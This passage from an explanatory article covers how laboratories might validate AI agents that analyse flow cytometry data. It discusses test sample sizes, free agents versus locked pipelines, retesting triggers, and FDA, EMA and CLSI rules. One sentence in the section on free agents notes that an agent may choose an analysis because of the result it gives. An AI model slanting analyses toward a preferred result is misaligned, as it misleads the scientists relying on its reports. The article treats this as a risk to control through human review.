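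The draft Annex 22 requires a new process to perform at least as well as the one it replaces. To apply this standard, a laboratory has to first measure how well its own analysts perform, which few may have done.

### How many test analyses are enough

Suppose an agent completes 60 representative analyses without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that happening would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

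p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A perfect score on 60 analyses is therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5%, or ten failures a year in a laboratory that runs 200 analyses annually. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of analyses gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 analyses without a failure. One failure in 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%.

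The calculation is valid only if the analyses are independent and resemble future work. Wells from one plate share a well map, a compensation matrix and usually a set of gates, so 60 of them are closer to one test than to 60. Results from 60 easy plates with a single cell line are weak evidence of how the agent will perform on blood samples stained with a dozen dyes.

The tests should also include the reviewer. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, recommends measuring the performance of the human and the AI together when a person takes part in the decision. A laboratory can give its usual reviewer the agent's test results, including those with planted faults, and count the errors that both miss. If the agent misses 10% of faults and the reviewer catches half of those, 5% go undetected.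 Measuring the agent's and reviewer's miss rates separately and multiplying them would be less reliable, because both may miss the same faults.

### A free agent or a locked pipeline

A laboratory can let the agent choose how to analyse each new plate, or it can have the agent draft a locked pipeline that people validate and then run on every later plate without the agent.

The locked pipeline is much easier to test. It gives the same answer each time it runs on the same file, so one run per test file is enough. If a free agent makes a mistake on one in ten runs of a particular file, a single test run will miss the problem 90% of the time. *Statement 26*, from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, suggests statistical techniques for deciding whether a system with varying output has passed. A free agent's test results describe an average over possible analyses, and the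 agent may analyse the next plate in a way that nobody has tested.

The locked pipeline can't adapt to swollen cells or a new plate layout. It also repeats on every plate any mistake that validation missed, while a free agent's mistakes may vary enough for somebody to notice. People have to write rules that stop the pipeline when the data look unusual, but they can't foresee every problem.

An agent that is free to choose its own steps can respond to an unusual plate, read an unfamiliar file format and propose an explanation for a failed control. But the laboratory loses repeatability, and the agent may choose an analysis because of the result it gives. The laboratory also has to do more review for as long as it uses the agent.

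For a screen that runs the same assay every week, the locked pipeline is the better choice. A free agent makes more sense for a new assay, where the result is a lead to follow up and a person will examine the whole analysis. The two can also be combined, with the locked code calculating every number and an agent inspecting the plots with permission only to raise an alarm. The agent can then raise a false alarm or miss a fault, but it can't alter the calculated values.

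### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, software, stains and instrument used in the test. The effect of changing any of these depends on whether the agent is still making decisions.

| Change | Free agent | Locked pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat the full set of tests | No new test if the model only drafted the code |
| Reworded prompt | Repeat the full set, with some new files | No new test unless the code changes |
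| New dye or antibody | New expert-gated files and compensation faults | The same, and people must approve new gates |
| New cytometer | New beads, stained controls and expert-gated files | The same |
| Updated software package | Compare old and new results on archived files | The same, and explain any difference |
| New cell type | New expert-gated files, mixtures and unusable files | The same, and check every stopping rule |

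The instrument matters partly because dyes behave differently on different machines. *AI in Flow Cytometry*, a column by Lye and Eberle that draws on discussions in a cytometry standards consortium, describes laboratories replacing some dyes because their cytometers lacked the necessary violet channels. One participant in those discussions warned that the colours some dyes emit vary with the power and shape of the laser beam. Lye and Eberle, who work for a contract research company and an equipment maker, argue that trained models tolerate such shifts less well than people do. Their argument is mainly about neural networks that process the measurements directly, but fixed gate coordinates have a similar weakness.

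The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 30* suggests back-to-back testing for a new model or package, which means running the old and new versions on the same historical data. The laboratory should compare the results file by file, because both versions might pass 57 of 60 analyses but fail on different ones, and the new failures could be in the assay the laboratory uses most.

A company may update a hosted model, or a cytometer's laser may weaken, without the laboratory deciding on it. Running the same few test files every month can reveal a change in the agent, and running fresh calibration beads can reveal a change in the cytometer.

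Trends in the results can expose a problem that no single result does. A consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company's AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. The company had trained it at a site that made sterile products, then used it at a packaging site. The tool looked for words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and rated every incident at the new site as low or medium risk. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. Someone found the pattern only by comparing several months of ratings by site. A cytometry laboratory could plot the share of events kept in the vehicle wells for each plate, and investigate if it drifts.

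### The rules in late 2026

The FDA's draft guidance applies to AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Companies first define the question, the AI's exact role and the risk. They then write a plan to show that the output is credible, carry it out, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate for that role.

Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the AI and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because both factors are high. In another, a model checks the fill level of every vial, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A mistake would be serious, but the risk is medium because the independent measurement reduces reliance on the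 model.

The guidance excludes drug discovery, so it does not cover an early screen like Robin's. It would probably cover an agent that analysed cytometry data for an animal safety study in a drug application. It was issued in January 2025 and is not binding. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's summary updated in October 2026, still describes it as a draft.

The draft Annex 22 is stricter. It covers AI models used in critical manufacturing work, which directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are fixed and always give the same output for the same input, and it states that large language models should not be used for such work. In less critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking the output. A locked script that a language model helped to write seems to be outside this ban, because it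 is ordinary code by the time it runs, but it would still have to meet the rules for computerised systems in Annex 11.

The ban may be dropped. The 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments, which suggested support for allowing generative AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in June and July 2026 to ask experts whether safeguards could make such models acceptable, and how a company could show that the safeguards still work after a model changes. The agency was still considering its position, according to its workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

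The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes voluntary standards for medical laboratories, published a validation guideline for cytometry, H62, in 2021. H62 covers the whole assay, from the instrument and stains to the analysis, and it predates agents that write their own code. If a laboratory validated an assay with people drawing the gates and then has an agent do the gating, it has changed part of the assay and should test at least that part again.

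Shared reference data would make all of this easier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Flow Cytometry Standards Consortium in 2020, mainly to support the manufacture of cell and gene therapies. DeRose, Wang and Qian's *Bridging the Gap for AI in Medicine* (2026), a November webinar by three of the consortium's working-group leaders, outlines its progress. One group is testing how accurately laboratories can express brightness in units of a standard dye, which would let them compare signals between machines. Another has published a comparison of laboratories' results from a test that counts T, B and natural killer cells, and has nearly finished one for CAR-T cells, which are T cells engineered to attack cancer. A third is working on common data formats and on criteria for evaluating AI systems.

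These studies could eventually supply files from many instruments with well-tested answers. Lye and Eberle describe the lack of standard reference datasets as an obstacle to comparing AI tools, so for now laboratories have to build their own test sets.

### When only another assay can settle the question

Some errors occur in the measurement itself, so an agent can reanalyse the files repeatedly, and an expert can check every gate, without finding them.

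Robin's beads, for example, glow only in acid. A drug that made the cell's digestive compartment more acidic could brighten the beads already inside it, and the cytometer would record more light from the same number of beads. The FCS files can't separate that effect from an increase in uptake. The laboratory could tell them apart by using beads whose brightness doesn't depend on acidity and counting those inside each cell under a microscope.

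The laboratory also needs a new experiment if the drug and vehicle wells were on separate plates, if someone may have pipetted the wrong drug, or if a drug may be fluorescent and the plate had no bead-free wells containing it.

Cells can also go missing, as those from well 47 did. Photographing the cells in the dish before loosening them would show how many there were and how many contained beads.

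A second assay can also settle a dispute about a gate. If two experts disagree over whether a cluster is debris or shrunken cells, a cell sorter can collect the events in that region for someone to examine under a microscope. This requires fresh sample, so the laboratory should keep some until the analysis is final.

The second assay should share as few weaknesses as possible with the first. Repeating the experiment with the same beads on another cytometer would test the instrument but would not address the acidity problem. A repeat in a different kind of cell, like Robin's follow-up in primary cells, would have the same weakness if it used the same beads.

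Few laboratories can afford a second assay for every result. A second assay is worth running when a result will lead to months of work or affect patients, or when a known artefact could explain the whole effect. It also reduces the laboratory's reliance on the agent, as measuring a sample of vials does in the FDA's example. The laboratory should decide beforehand what will count as confirmation, because the two numbers need not match. A drug could raise average brightness by 50% and the number of beads per cell by 30% without either measurement being wrong.
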